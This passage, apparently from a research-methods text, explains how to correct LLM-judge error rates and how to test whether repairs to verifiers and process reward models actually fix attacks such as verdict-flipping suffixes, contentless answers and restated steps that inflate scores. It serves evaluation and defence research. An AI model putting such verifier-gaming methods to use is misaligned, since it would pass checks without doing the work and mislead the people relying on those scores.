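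A full correction needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of failures that it recognises as failures. Then

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulates a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, on a test where the true rate is 50%. The measured rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. Solving the equation for the true rate gives

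true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and recovers the 50%. For a judge near chance, sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, so the denominator is close to zero and a tiny error in the measured rate becomes a huge error in the result. No correction can rescue such a judge.

The simulation keeps the judge's error rates fixed, which may not be realistic when one condition contains attacked text. Suppose an attack and its control both truly succeed 10% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 on the control's output and only 0.75 on the attack's. The measured success rates will be 13.5% for the control and 31.5% for the attack, an apparent effect of 18 points when the true effect is zero. Correcting both conditions with the same pair of error rates would preserve or even enlarge this false effect.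 The experimenter has to estimate the error rates separately for each condition, by having people rate random samples of outputs without knowing which condition they came from. The samples must include outputs that the judge did not flag.

Agreement among several judges is no substitute for human ratings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 971 replies that at most one of its four judges had classified correctly, and released them as a dataset called JudgeStressTest. To check that the difficulty wasn't peculiar to a few judges, the paper tested each judge on replies that all the others had misclassified. Three of the judges, whose overall accuracy was 51–59%, were right about only 17–30% of these replies. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed the same.

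The same problem can arise when a model checks whether an edit preserved the right verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna, which checked the misleading sentences for Hu and colleagues, was also one of the models they misled. A sentence that led Luna to misread the evidence when Luna was a target might also have led it to misjudge how well the sentence was supported when Luna was the checker.

### Repair as a test of the cause

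If a particular cue causes the verifier's errors, removing the verifier's dependence on it should stop the attack without affecting ordinary answers. Repairing the verifier this way is a stronger test than removing the cue from the attack text. Deleting one word from the Jev suffixes stopped nearly all the flips, but this showed only that those suffixes depended on the word, not that Jev would be safe if it no longer responded to it.

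A failed attack alone doesn't show that a repair worked as intended, because a verifier that rejects everything would also stop the attack. The table lists the expected results for three kinds of repair.

| After the repair | The repair removed the real cause | The verifier became stricter in general | The repair blocked known strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | Fails | Fails | Fails |
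| Random control | About the same | Succeeds less often | About the same |
| Correct ordinary answers | Still accepted | Accepted less often | Still accepted |
| New search with the same budget | Finds much less | Finds less | Succeeds again |

Zhao and colleagues' verifier comes closest to the first pattern because, after being trained to reject the opening sentences of solutions, it also rejected blank answers and stayed about as accurate on ordinary ones. A new search for contentless answers, with equal budgets before and after the repair, would test whether the repair had removed the underlying weakness.

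A repair also needs its own control, because retraining can change a verifier in many ways. The control is a second verifier that gets the same amount of extra training but without the examples that target the cue. Goodfellow and colleagues used a similar control for images and found that training on random changes of the same size hardly protected a network from crafted ones.

A repair for one attack should also leave the results of unrelated attacks unchanged. To counter restated steps, Shihab and colleagues tried subtracting 0.02 from a chain's score for every step. Afterwards, 13% of chains with restated steps still had a score increase large enough to trigger an alarm, compared with an inflation rate of 22.4% for the original scores. But the corresponding figures for reordered chains were 22% and 32.8%, even though reordering doesn't change the number of steps. If the two sets of figures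 come from comparable chains, a length penalty can't explain the fall for reordered chains, so the fall for restated steps isn't good evidence that length caused the inflation.

For restated steps, a better repair would be to score each chain by its lowest step score instead of the average and repeat the comparison with filler, which requires no retraining. If averaging caused the inflation, the inflation should largely disappear under the new rule, while the scores of unedited chains should predict correctness about as well as before. If restatements still raised the scores and filler of the same length didn't, the PRM itself would be rewarding repetition.
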